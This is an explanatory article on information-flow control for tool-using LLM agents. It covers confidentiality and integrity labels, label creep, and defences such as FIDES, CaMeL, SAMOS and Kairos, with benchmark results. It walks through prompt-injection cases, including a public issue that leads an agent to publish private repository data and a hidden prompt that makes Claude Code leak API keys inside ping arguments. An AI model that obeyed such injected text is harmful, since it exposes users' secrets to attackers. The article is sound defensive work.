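# Information-flow control and time-decaying sensitivity labels for LLM agents that use tools

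## Labels, sources and sinks: the basic ideas

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where data may go after a program has read it. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as the program copies and combines the data, and checks the label before the program sends anything out or changes anything. The theory dates from the 1970s, when the standard example was a government computer on which no process should be able to move the contents of a top-secret file into an unclassified one. In recent years researchers have applied it to agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads files and web pages and acts through software tools. Over a long agent session, restrictive labels tend to accumulate until they block nearly every action, a problem called label creep. One proposed remedy, called decay, lets a label's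 effect weaken as time passes.

### The agent loop and a running example

An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with more text, which is either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the program, not the model, decides whether to execute the call. The program can therefore check labels before the call runs. If the call goes ahead, the program appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply.

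A model's context is all the text it receives before its next output. The context grows with every tool call, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says the company's coding agent could make hundreds of these calls in a single turn. Text that the agent read early on is normally still in the context when the model writes something much later.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an application cannot connect to its database and to report the problem on the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can read and file bug reports. At minute 0, the agent reads a configuration file that contains the database password. At minute 0.5, it reads a public web page about the error message. At minute 5, it posts to the tracker. Both the password and the text of the web page are in the model's context when it writes the post.

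The configuration file and the web page are sources here, meaning files or tools from which labelled data enters the agent. The call that posts to the tracker is a sink, meaning a tool call that sends data out of the agent or changes something in the world. One tool can be both. Costa and colleagues give the example of a web search, which brings in untrusted text but may also leave a publicly visible trace, for instance in a website's visitor statistics. Strictly speaking, the fetch at minute 0.5 is also a sink, because the agent makes it with the password in context and could put the password into the address. The example assumes that the developer typed the page's address into the request and that the policy allows such fetches, so the post is the only sink of concern.

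### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone has written into data an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe it as data that the agent obeys when it was only meant to read it. Prompt injection is possible because a model takes in text from the user and text from a stranger as one sequence, as *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security measurements for agents, explains. An application can state in words which part came from whom, but the model's next output still depends on the whole sequence.

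Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building label tracking into coding agents, describes an attack similar to the running example. Researchers showed that a stranger could open an issue in a public code repository asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both would then fetch the private data and post it as a public comment.

Labels record where text came from, so the check at the sink gives the same result whether or not anyone has recognised an attack in the text. They also cover mistakes the model makes when there is no attacker. Another defence is to scan incoming text for instructions, which Garby and colleagues call an arms race because each new detector prompts a new evasion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies, reports that persistent attackers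 have consistently got past both such detectors and explicit markers around the data.

### Two kinds of label

A confidentiality label specifies who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label indicates how far the data can be trusted. A label that marks data as derived from a sensitive or untrusted source is called a taint, and data with such a label is tainted.

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of work, credits Kenneth Biba with observing that integrity is confidentiality in reverse. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations, integrity keeps it from arriving from the wrong sources, and the same mechanisms can track both. The symmetry is imperfect because a program can also damage the integrity of its data by computing incorrectly, without any outside contact. This matters for language models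 because they sometimes misread text. The label "trusted" describes only where a text came from, so a model's faulty summary of a trusted file would still carry that label.

In practice, labels usually depend on where data comes from, not what it contains. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a version of GitHub's tool server that labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is crude, since a private repository may well contain text pasted from the web. But it is easy to audit, and an attacker cannot change a label by writing persuasive text.

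By this convention, the configuration file is confidential and trusted, and the web page is public and untrusted. The developer's request counts as public and trusted, the default Costa and colleagues use for user messages.

### Combining labels: Denning's lattice

An agent's output usually depends on several inputs, so the system needs a rule for combining their labels. Denning (1976) provided one in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a set of security classes (here called labels), a relation that defines which flows between classes are allowed, and an operation that gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. She showed that under modest assumptions these form a lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a join. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them.

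Her assumptions follow from what it means for information to flow. A program that copies *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c* has in effect copied *a* into *c*, so a policy that permits both steps must also permit the direct copy, or it contradicts itself. Similarly, a policy that lets a program write *a* + *b* into *c* must let it write *a* there, because *b* may be zero. Data that combines several inputs must therefore be at least as restricted as each of them. In practice, a checker can join all the input labels and compare the result with the destination once, instead of comparing each input separately, which is convenient when an agent has several hundred tool results in its context.

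In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these properties. A document that combines medical and financial information may flow only into objects marked with both, so labels combine by union. Many agent systems instead write a confidentiality label as the set of people who may read the data. These labels combine by intersection, because only someone who could read both source documents may read a text derived from them.

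Microsoft works this through with email. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered messages. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who has no clearance for the figures, has written to Alex separately. A reply that draws on both messages has the reader set

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Had Priya copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. Nobody in this story is an attacker.

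For integrity the simplest scheme has two labels. Trusted combined with trusted gives trusted, and any mixture with an untrusted part is untrusted.

A full label pairs a confidentiality value with an integrity value. If confidentiality also has just two values, public and secret, there are four possible pairs:

- At the bottom, free to flow anywhere, is (public, trusted).
- In the middle are (secret, trusted) and (public, untrusted), and neither may flow into the other.
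- At the top is (secret, untrusted), which may flow nowhere but to its own level.

The configuration file and the web page have the two middle labels, and the join of those labels is the top label, the most restrictive in the scheme. The agent's context therefore carries the top label after thirty seconds of ordinary work.

Denning also distinguished objects whose label is fixed from objects whose label changes with their contents. She thought a system with only changing labels would be impractical, because an unclassified user could raise his own clearance by opening a top-secret file. An agent needs both kinds. Its context takes on the join of the labels of everything that enters it, while the public tracker has a fixed label that includes everyone as a reader. The check compares the two labels.

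### Explicit and implicit flow

Data can reach a sink without appearing in it. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, made the point with two short statements, in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When the program ends, *y* equals *x*, whichever value *x* had, even though no statement copies *x* into *y*. If *x* is 1, the second assignment never runs, and the fact that it didn't run reveals the value of *x*. They called this an implicit flow, in contrast to the explicit flow of an ordinary assignment such as `y := x`.

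In an explicit flow, data reaches a sink because the agent copies or rewords it in the arguments of a tool call. In an implicit flow, the data affects which action the agent takes, but its content does not appear in the arguments. Garby and colleagues give an example in which an injected instruction makes an agent email the single word "rich!" to an attacker if a customer's balance exceeds some threshold. The email contains no figure from the account, but the attacker learns that the balance is above the threshold.

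Both kinds can occur in the running example. If the agent pastes the line with the password into its bug report, the flow is explicit. An implicit flow could occur if the developer has asked the agent to open a ticket titled "change default credentials" if the password is the factory setting. The ticket would not contain the password, but any reader could look it up in the manual. If there were no ticket, someone who knew of the request could infer that the password was not the factory setting. Implicit flows can also affect integrity. For example, a web page may lead the agent to close an issue, even though the call that closes it contains only the issue's number.

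### Noninterference

The strictest standard in the field covers explicit and implicit flows together. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it under the name of noninterference, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it compactly: one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second goes on to see. Sabelfeld and Myers write the condition for a program *C* as

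$$\forall s_1, s_2:\quad s_1 =_L s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C(s_1) \approx_L C(s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two starting states. $=_L$ means that they have the same public ("low") data but may have different secrets, and $\approx_L$ means that an observer who sees only public results cannot tell the two runs apart. The formula therefore means that changing the secrets does not affect anything the public can see.

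To apply the test to the coding agent, we compare two runs whose inputs are identical except for the password in the configuration file. The agent fails if the password causes any difference in the public posts, whether that difference is the password itself or a missing ticket. To test integrity, we vary the web page instead and check whether the post changes.

Language models add a complication because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Garby and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for agents has to be probabilistic, covering how likely each public output is. Otherwise, an attacker who could run the agent many times might infer a secret from small shifts in how often each output appears.

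Working agents probably cannot meet this standard. Costa and colleagues argue that it would in effect forbid every publicly visible write after any call that may have read a secret, and their own system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property that restricts only explicit flows. Their argument seems right for an agent like the one in the example. The developer wants a bug report informed by the configuration file, so the task requires the file to have some influence on the post.

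### Why permissions are not enough

Most computer systems protect data through access control, which specifies who may open which file or use which service. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that these checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation. Once a program has legitimately opened a file, the permission system does not control what the program does with the contents.

The coding agent needs permission to read the configuration file to diagnose the fault, and permission to post on the tracker because the developer asked it to post there. It should not post what it read in the file, but a list that grants or withholds each permission separately cannot express that restriction. Denning described her model as separating the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and said that a practical system needs controls on both.

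A system can imitate flow control with permissions alone. Denning and Denning describe older systems that let a process open its inputs and outputs only if every input was allowed to flow into every output, even where an output depended on just a few of the inputs. Such a rule is safe and easy to build, but the agent would have to give up either the configuration file or the tracker for the whole session, which would make the developer's task impossible.

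An attack on Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, shows how secrets can leak through a permitted command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that a malicious prompt hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read API keys (passwords for online services) from a configuration file. The agent then passed the keys to `ping`, a small network utility, as part of an internet address, and the routine lookup of that address delivered them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was on its list of harmless commands. Its inclusion can be called an error, and the paper also counts the attack as a case of excessive privilege. But whoever writes such a list has to anticipate every way a command might carry data, whatever the data. A flow rule would have checked whether the command's arguments derived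 from the secret file. Someone would still have to recognise `ping` as a sink, so the rule would not remove the need for a list.

### The example with its labels

Here, "team" means the developers who may know the database password. In the basic form of tracking, the context's label is the join of the labels of everything that has entered it, and the model's output gets the same label.

| Minute | Event | Label of the item | Label of the context |
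|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer's request arrives | everyone, trusted | everyone, trusted |
| 0 | The agent reads the configuration file | team, trusted | team, trusted |
| 0.5 | The agent reads the web page | everyone, untrusted | team, untrusted |
| 5 | The model proposes a public post | team, untrusted | team, untrusted |

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules to check before a tool call. A call that sends data out may proceed only if everyone who can see the destination is allowed to read the data. A call with consequences may proceed only if it derives from trusted data alone. The first rule guards against leaks, and the second guards against untrusted data influencing what the agent does. The post at minute 5 breaks both rules.

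The first danger is that the password leaks. This can happen without an attacker, because a model trying to write a thorough bug report may include the full connection settings, including the password. The second is that a hostile page influences what the agent posts. The page might induce the agent to recommend a malicious download to everyone who reads the tracker, without any secret leaving the team. The two dangers can also combine, if the page contains instructions to quote the configuration file. In that case, the confidentiality rule would not stop the page from taking control of the agent, but it would limit what an attacker could do with that control. The integrity rule alone would let secrets out only when no untrusted text was involved, on the assumption that the user intended the release.

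Even if the draft at minute 5 were harmless, containing only an accurate description of a timeout error and no trace of the password or the page, it would still be labeled "team, untrusted" and the check would still refuse it. These rules also don't depend on elapsed time, so the verdict would be the same at minute 1 or after five hours.

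## How labels pass from files and web pages to tool calls

### Where labels come from

The information needed for a confidentiality label often exists already. An email lists its sender and recipients, a shared document has an access list, and a chat channel has members. Costa and colleagues treated the people in an email's address fields as its only readers. This is sometimes wrong, because a recipient may have forwarded the message, but the error makes the label too strict and causes a needless refusal, not a leak. A destination's label can come from similar records. In Microsoft's prototype, the policy for posting to a Teams channel fetches the channel's current members and checks that each one is allowed to read the text.

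Integrity is harder to label, because few systems record whether a file's contents can be trusted. Costa and colleagues mention the option of labeling data with the set of people who could have written it. A text based on two documents then gets the union of their sets, since anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the text. Most systems use only two values, trusted and untrusted, and treat everything from the open web as untrusted.

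A single tool result can also mix data of different kinds. In an email, for example, the mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. Labels can therefore apply to individual fields of a result. Microsoft's prototype sends these labels as extra metadata in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools.

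Few existing tools supply labels, but MCP lets developers add hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, deals with an open set of outside sources, or can destroy something. Microsoft suggests using such facts to assign cautious labels, treating results from tools that reach outside sources as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the hints being correct.

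A classifier could also assign labels. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. They add that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's text got past the detector, every later check would accept it as trusted.

Developers will also forget to label some tools. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, the software checks three places for a label: each item a tool returns, the tool's declaration, and the labels of the tool's inputs. By default, it treats a tool result without any label as untrusted and public. This default is strict only for integrity, because public is the most permissive confidentiality value, yet the documentation describes it as failing closed. If nobody had labelled the tool that reads the configuration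 file, the database password would enter the agent as public data, and the confidentiality rule would allow the agent to post it to the issue tracker. The integrity rule might still stop the post, but in the documentation's example, the tool that posts comments declares only a confidentiality limit.

Later checks cannot fix a wrong label. If a system labels a whole private repository as trusted, an injection pasted into it passes every integrity check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that label tracking blocks injections by design, provided that the labels are appropriate and the policies are correct.

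### The basic planner in FIDES

FIDES, short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System, is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025. It does its tracking in the planner, the part of the agent's program that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. They first describe a basic planner, which stores the conversation so far and a single label for all of it. It works as follows:

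1. A message arrives with its own label, $\ell_m$. The planner appends it to the conversation and updates the context label: $\ell_c \leftarrow \ell_c \sqcup \ell_m$, where $\sqcup$ is the join.
2. The planner sends the conversation to the model and gives the model's output the label $\ell_c$.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label.
4. The program compares these labels with the policy for that tool.
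5. If the call passes, the program runs it. The result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read, and goes back to step 1 as a new message.

If the call violates the policy, the formal version of the algorithm stops the whole run. In the experiments, the program instead told the model that the policy had blocked the call, so that the model could try something else.

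A join is never less restrictive than the labels it combines, so the context label can only stay the same or become stricter during a run. The planner also can't determine which inputs the model used, so an error message copied from the developer's request gets the same label as a sentence from a hostile web page if both are in the context. Some researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an output and join only those inputs' labels, but FIDES doesn't do this.

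### Variables and the quarantined model

FIDES is a more elaborate planner that keeps data with restrictive labels out of the context. When a tool result arrives, the planner compares the label of each part with the label of the context. A part whose label is no stricter goes into the conversation. The planner stores any other part in a separate memory, under a generated name called a variable, and puts only the name into the conversation. For example, the model might receive a list of emails with readable dates but variable names in place of the message bodies. The context label stays the same because the model has not received the hidden text.

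The model can still use a variable as an argument in a tool call. Just before the call runs, the program replaces the variable's name with the stored content and its label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the tool and the recipient follow from the user's request, and only the text comes from the emails. A policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text. An instruction hidden in one of the emails would then reach the colleague as text, but it could not redirect the message to someone else.

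The main model can forward emails without reading them, but a model has to read them to write a summary. FIDES therefore has a query tool that passes a question and some variables to a quarantined model, which has no tools and no access to the main conversation. This can be a different model or a second instance of the same one. Simon Willison described this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables the model read. A hostile email can still spoil the answer, for instance by inducing the quarantined model to return an empty summary, but it can't make that model send or delete anything.

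Hidden variables become a problem when the agent's next step depends on their contents. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. To determine whether there is a request, the planner can either inspect the emails, which reveals them to the main model and joins their label into the context, or query the quarantined model for a yes or no.

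Constrained decoding makes this second option safer by restricting a model's output to a prescribed format, such as "true" or "false", or one item from a fixed list. FIDES adds the format to the label and orders formats by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer up to free text. A policy can then allow the planner to act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the attacker controls only one bit. In the meeting example, the planner reveals that bit, uses the quarantined model to extract the details into another variable, and passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. The email's sender still determines the time and the guests. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it, so their results do not show how well it works.

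The policy check differs by tool. In the experiments, the agent could make payments or change passwords only if the decision came from a trusted context. It could send an email or a chat message if either every recipient was allowed to read the content or the decision came from a trusted context. Adding participants to a calendar event required both. Accepting either condition for messages is a form of declassification, because it assumes that a user who asks for a message to be sent also agrees to release its contents.

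### The configuration file in both planners

In the running example, the agent reads the configuration file that contains the database password, then reads the web page, and then drafts a post for the public issue tracker. Each label below lists the permitted readers, then the degree of trust.

| Step | Basic planner: context | FIDES: context | FIDES: new variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | everyone, trusted | everyone, trusted | none |
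| The agent reads the configuration file | team, trusted | everyone, trusted | file: team, trusted |
| The agent reads the web page | team, untrusted | everyone, trusted | page: everyone, untrusted |
| The quarantined model writes a diagnosis from both | step not available | everyone, trusted | diagnosis: team, untrusted |
| The model proposes the post | team, untrusted | everyone, trusted | none; the text of the post is the diagnosis |

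With the basic planner, the proposed post breaks both rules, as before. With FIDES, the page never enters the context that produces the decision to post, so it can't influence the choice of tool or destination. But the text of the post is still restricted to the team, so the program also blocks this post if the policy requires the confidentiality rule.

The either/or policy from the experiments would allow the post, because the call came from a trusted context. This seems dangerous here, because the quarantined model read the file and the page together, and a hostile page could have made it copy the password into the diagnosis. The tested policy checks the trust label of the call but not those of its arguments. The stricter integrity rule that Costa and colleagues set out earlier in their paper also requires trusted arguments, so it would have stopped the post.

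The agent has two better plans. It could ask the quarantined model about the web page alone, and the answer would be labeled "everyone, untrusted". Posting that text would satisfy the confidentiality rule, and also the integrity rule if that rule covers only the call. However, the report would contain nothing learned from the configuration file. The agent could instead ask the quarantined model which of four causes fits both documents: a wrong address, a wrong port, bad credentials or a timeout. The answer carries at most two bits. If the policy allows an answer that small, the main model can read it and write the report in its own words without seeing the password.

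The table follows Costa and colleagues' definition of the planner, but the version they tested hid only untrusted data. Automatic hiding in Microsoft's Agent Framework also covers only untrusted results. In both systems, the configuration file would enter the context unhidden, and the context label would be "team, trusted" from then on.

### CaMeL: fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, uses a quarantined model too, but it fixes the plan earlier. One model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and attaches capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks these capabilities before each tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the design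 as separating control flow from data flow by planning before executing.

For the database fault, CaMeL's program might read the file, fetch the page, have the quarantined model write a diagnosis and post the result. Because the diagnosis would come from the configuration file, a policy that restricts data to the file's permitted readers would block the post, just as in FIDES. The two systems differ if the web page lists a firewall rule as the usual cause and the firewall's log as the place to confirm it. A FIDES planner can reveal the page, accept the stricter label and go on to read the log. A CaMeL plan cannot depend on results the agent obtains along the way, as Kolluri and colleagues put it, so the agent will not read the log unless the program already included that step. This restriction also prevents a hostile page from altering the plan.

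Planning once also uses fewer tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested versions of both designs on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the token use of an undefended agent. The one based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step. Screen-based work involves many small steps, so the gap is probably smaller for agents that make a few large tool calls.

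### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark places an agent in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, pairing each user task with every injection task in the same setting. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them. All figures are averages over five runs in 2025.

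With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21 without checks. With checks, none succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo's automatic scorer recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues rejected these after inspection because the scorer sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a call that the policy then blocks.

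The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner and model | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, GPT-4o | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Basic, o1 | off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic, o1 | on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
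| FIDES, o1 | on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged equally across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of the tasks with either model. Basic tracking cut this to 42% with GPT-4o and 44% with o1, while FIDES reached 50% and 61%. Variables recovered part of the loss from tracking, and they recovered more with o1, the stronger model, which made fewer mistakes with variable names.

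Travel is the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy permits even in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential data leaves. Enforcing the policy therefore did little harm to the basic planner there, and FIDES only made the work more complicated. In banking, Costa and colleagues found that the agent must read something before it can know what to do in about 44% of tasks, compared with 5% in the workspace. Several banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids no matter how good the model is.

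Hiding data can also make an agent act on less information than it should have. In one task, the agent is told to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was hidden in a variable. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

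I would read the zero successful attacks as evidence about the checking and not about the labels. -- 

Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injection tasks targeted it, so their labels relied on knowledge of the attacks that nobody who deploys an agent has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also class FIDES as an unrefereed preprint and CaMeL as refereed work in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' behaviour.

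### Later tests

Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, think the comparison with an unprotected agent is misleading. Commercial agents usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, and the 84% figure doesn't account for the burden of those approvals. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that must ask before every consequential call finished 24.3% of tasks this way. Basic label tracking raised the share to 35.5%, because the agent had to ask only when a call broke the policy, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%. A newer version, which tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%.

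*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a test, run outside Microsoft, of the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent, with 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. The policy cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 1.5%, but also cut task completion from 79.0% to 32.2%. This agent did not hide data in variables, so the result is best compared with the basic planner's 42%. It confirms that using a single label for the whole context greatly reduces task completion, but the test did not measure the benefit of variables. A policy based on where each argument of a call came from and whether the user had asked for the action allowed 57.3% of the tasks, with 1.7% of attacks succeeding.

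Kolluri and colleagues give no separate figure for CaMeL, citing only a joint one from the 2025 papers, in which policies of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared their defence of the same name with several that, like CaMeL, work inside the agent's software framework. On AgentDojo, these either let slightly fewer attacks succeed than Kairos but completed less than half as many tasks, or let more attacks succeed and completed fewer tasks. Defences that fix the plan in advance completed almost no work on open-ended tasks. These measurements come from the developers of a competing defence, but one would expect fixed plans to do badly on such tasks, because a coding agent often can't know which files matter until it has opened a few.

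### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft now ships FIDES as part of its Agent Framework. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation marked it as experimental and available only in Python. A developer turns it on in the agent's configuration, labels the tools that bring in data, and sets limits on the tools that send data out or change something. The confidentiality levels are public, private, and a top level for credentials and personal data.

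The documentation follows an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker opens a public issue that looks like an ordinary report but ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply. In the version where the main model can see the issue, the attack goes like this:

- The agent reads the issue, and the context becomes untrusted and public.
- The model follows the instruction and reads the secrets file. The framework allows this, and the context becomes untrusted and private.
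- The model tries to post a comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

In the default setting, the framework would store the issue's text in a variable, hidden from the model. The agent would have to query a quarantined model about the text.

Developers can have the framework block a violation, ask a person, or only track labels and log violations. The last option helps them find out how often the policy would interrupt ordinary work. According to the documentation, this might happen often, because once an untrusted issue has entered the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft lists two possible remedies: labels that apply to single messages, and label decay linked to compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary.

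GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has a similar experimental feature. According to Microsoft, it keeps one context label, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to the next call. So far it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server. For other servers, Microsoft has published a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and adds the labels. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it and choose a policy.

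### SAMOS: enforcement at a gateway

SAMOS relies only on a gateway. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) presents it as a simpler alternative to FIDES and CaMeL, arguing that labelling individual pieces of data is hard at scale. SAMOS instead gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes, each either high or low. Every call passes through the gateway, which keeps a single label for the session and updates it after each call. The agent and its planner need no changes beyond a new address for their tools.

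Ntousakis worked through the GitHub attack that Microsoft also uses as an example, in which an issue in a public repository causes the agent to publish data from a private one. With SAMOS, the session has a low label after the agent lists the public issues, so the gateway blocks the agent when it then tries to open the private repository.

SAMOS stops the attack by refusing the private read, which is earlier than the usual flow rule would step in. Denning's model lets data move from a public source to a private destination, so an agent that has read public text may then read private text. Its context becomes private, and the system refuses the later attempt to publish. SAMOS would presumably also block a developer's request for a private summary of how some public issues relate to private code, although nothing would leak. The thesis reports only this one attack and no benchmark results,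 so it doesn't show how often SAMOS would block harmless requests like this.

The case also shows that a single label doesn't fit every tool, since GitHub's server reads files from public and private repositories with the same tool. Ntousakis suggests either making the tool return a label with each result, which means labelling data again, or splitting it into a public and a private version. He names manual annotation as the main limitation, and also considers two levels too coarse.

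A gateway of this kind can check only the calls that go through it. Coding agents can usually run their own commands and scripts, and a script could read the configuration file and send it over the network without calling any tool that SAMOS has labelled. Hempel and colleagues make this objection to defences that depend on a declared set of tools. Kairos instead runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and checks every file change and network request at the machine's boundary, whether a tool call or a script caused it.

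Moving the checks there improves coverage but makes tracking worse, because the monitor can't see how data moves inside the agent. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent does not deliberately encode values to hide where they came from. A strict version of Kairos, which refused everything its policy could not approve, completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's benign tasks. The full version holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues, then has a language model decide whether to allow them. It completed 85.1% of those tasks, about the same as an unprotected agent, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded.

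## Why labels accumulate, and how to keep only those that matter

In an ordinary program, the code shows which values a result depends on. After `c = a + b`, `c` depends on `a` and `b`, but not on a secret stored in `d`. A language model has no such statements to inspect. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes the probabilities for each token from all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote. A line in a configuration file may therefore slightly affect the wording of a bug report that the model writes hundreds of messages later.

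Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a system can currently assume only that a model's output carries the union of its inputs' labels. This is the join rule of basic tracking, which never misses a dependency but also includes the labels of many inputs that did not affect the output.

Label creep arises in agents when a label spreads from a source to the material derived from it. Deleting the configuration file from the context would not be enough to lower the label again, because the agent's notes about the file and the results of any search it prompted would still carry that label.

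### A ten-step session

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps one session open all afternoon. The agent works on the database fault and then does two small, unrelated jobs. The developer approves each refused call so that the session can continue. The table covers only confidentiality. Its assumptions are that every source except the configuration file is public and that a request to a public server reveals its arguments to outsiders.

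| Step | Call | What the call draws on | Context label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the configuration file | the request | team | allowed |
| 2 | Read the public source code on the developer's disk | the request | team | allowed |
| 3 | Run the tests on the developer's machine | the source code | team | allowed |
| 4 | Search the public tracker for similar reports | the error message in the request | team | refused |
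| 5 | Post a report on the tracker | the error message, and the port number in the configuration file | team | refused |
| 6 | Correct a spelling mistake in the local readme file | the readme | team | allowed |
| 7 | Publish the corrected readme | the readme | team | refused |
| 8 | Look up a software licence on a public website | the developer's next request | team | refused |
| 9 | Answer a stranger's question about the licence | the licence | team | refused |
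| 10 | Email the team a summary of the work | everything above | team | allowed |

The check refuses five calls, and only the one at step 5 uses anything from the configuration file. Approving a call does not help with the next one, because the context keeps its label. If the agent had read the file last, all the public calls would have gone through. If the agent had read an untrusted web page at step 1, the same thing would have happened with integrity, and every later call with consequences would have needed approval.

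Approvals also become less useful as a safeguard when they are frequent. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that users who face constant prompts may approve bad requests without thinking, or stop using the system. The developer could instead clear the context between jobs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but see a drawback in the agent losing what it has learned. Even a fresh session might pick up the label again by reading the corrected readme, which strict tracking would label "team" because the agent wrote it with the password in context.

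### One label for the session or one for each item

The simplest way to retain more detail is to label each item separately. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for an agent's memory, as part of an operating-system layer that controls what agents read, remember and do. In its example, a session contains a user preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted, public). A single label for the session would be the join of these, untrusted and secret, and every memory from the session would inherit it. The agent then could not rely on the user's preference for an important action, or mention it in public, even though the user had stated it openly.

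AgentKernel divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories, and identifies which segments support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory. The preference would keep its trusted, public label because the email and the web excerpt did not contribute to it.

Session labels are safe but imprecise. Item labels are more precise, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are only as sound as the system's judgement of which segments support which memory. If a hostile web page contains text laid out to look like a message from the user, and the system attributes it to the user, the attacker's text is stored as a trusted memory. A session label would have marked it untrusted, along with everything else in the session. AgentKernel leaves this risk in place and uses separate limits on what tools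 may do as a backstop.

Even when each item has its own label, the labels are joined once a model reads all three items, so its output is again labeled "untrusted, secret". To benefit from separate labels, a system has to keep some items away from the model. FIDES does this by hiding them in variables. The methods below instead try to find out which items an output needs.

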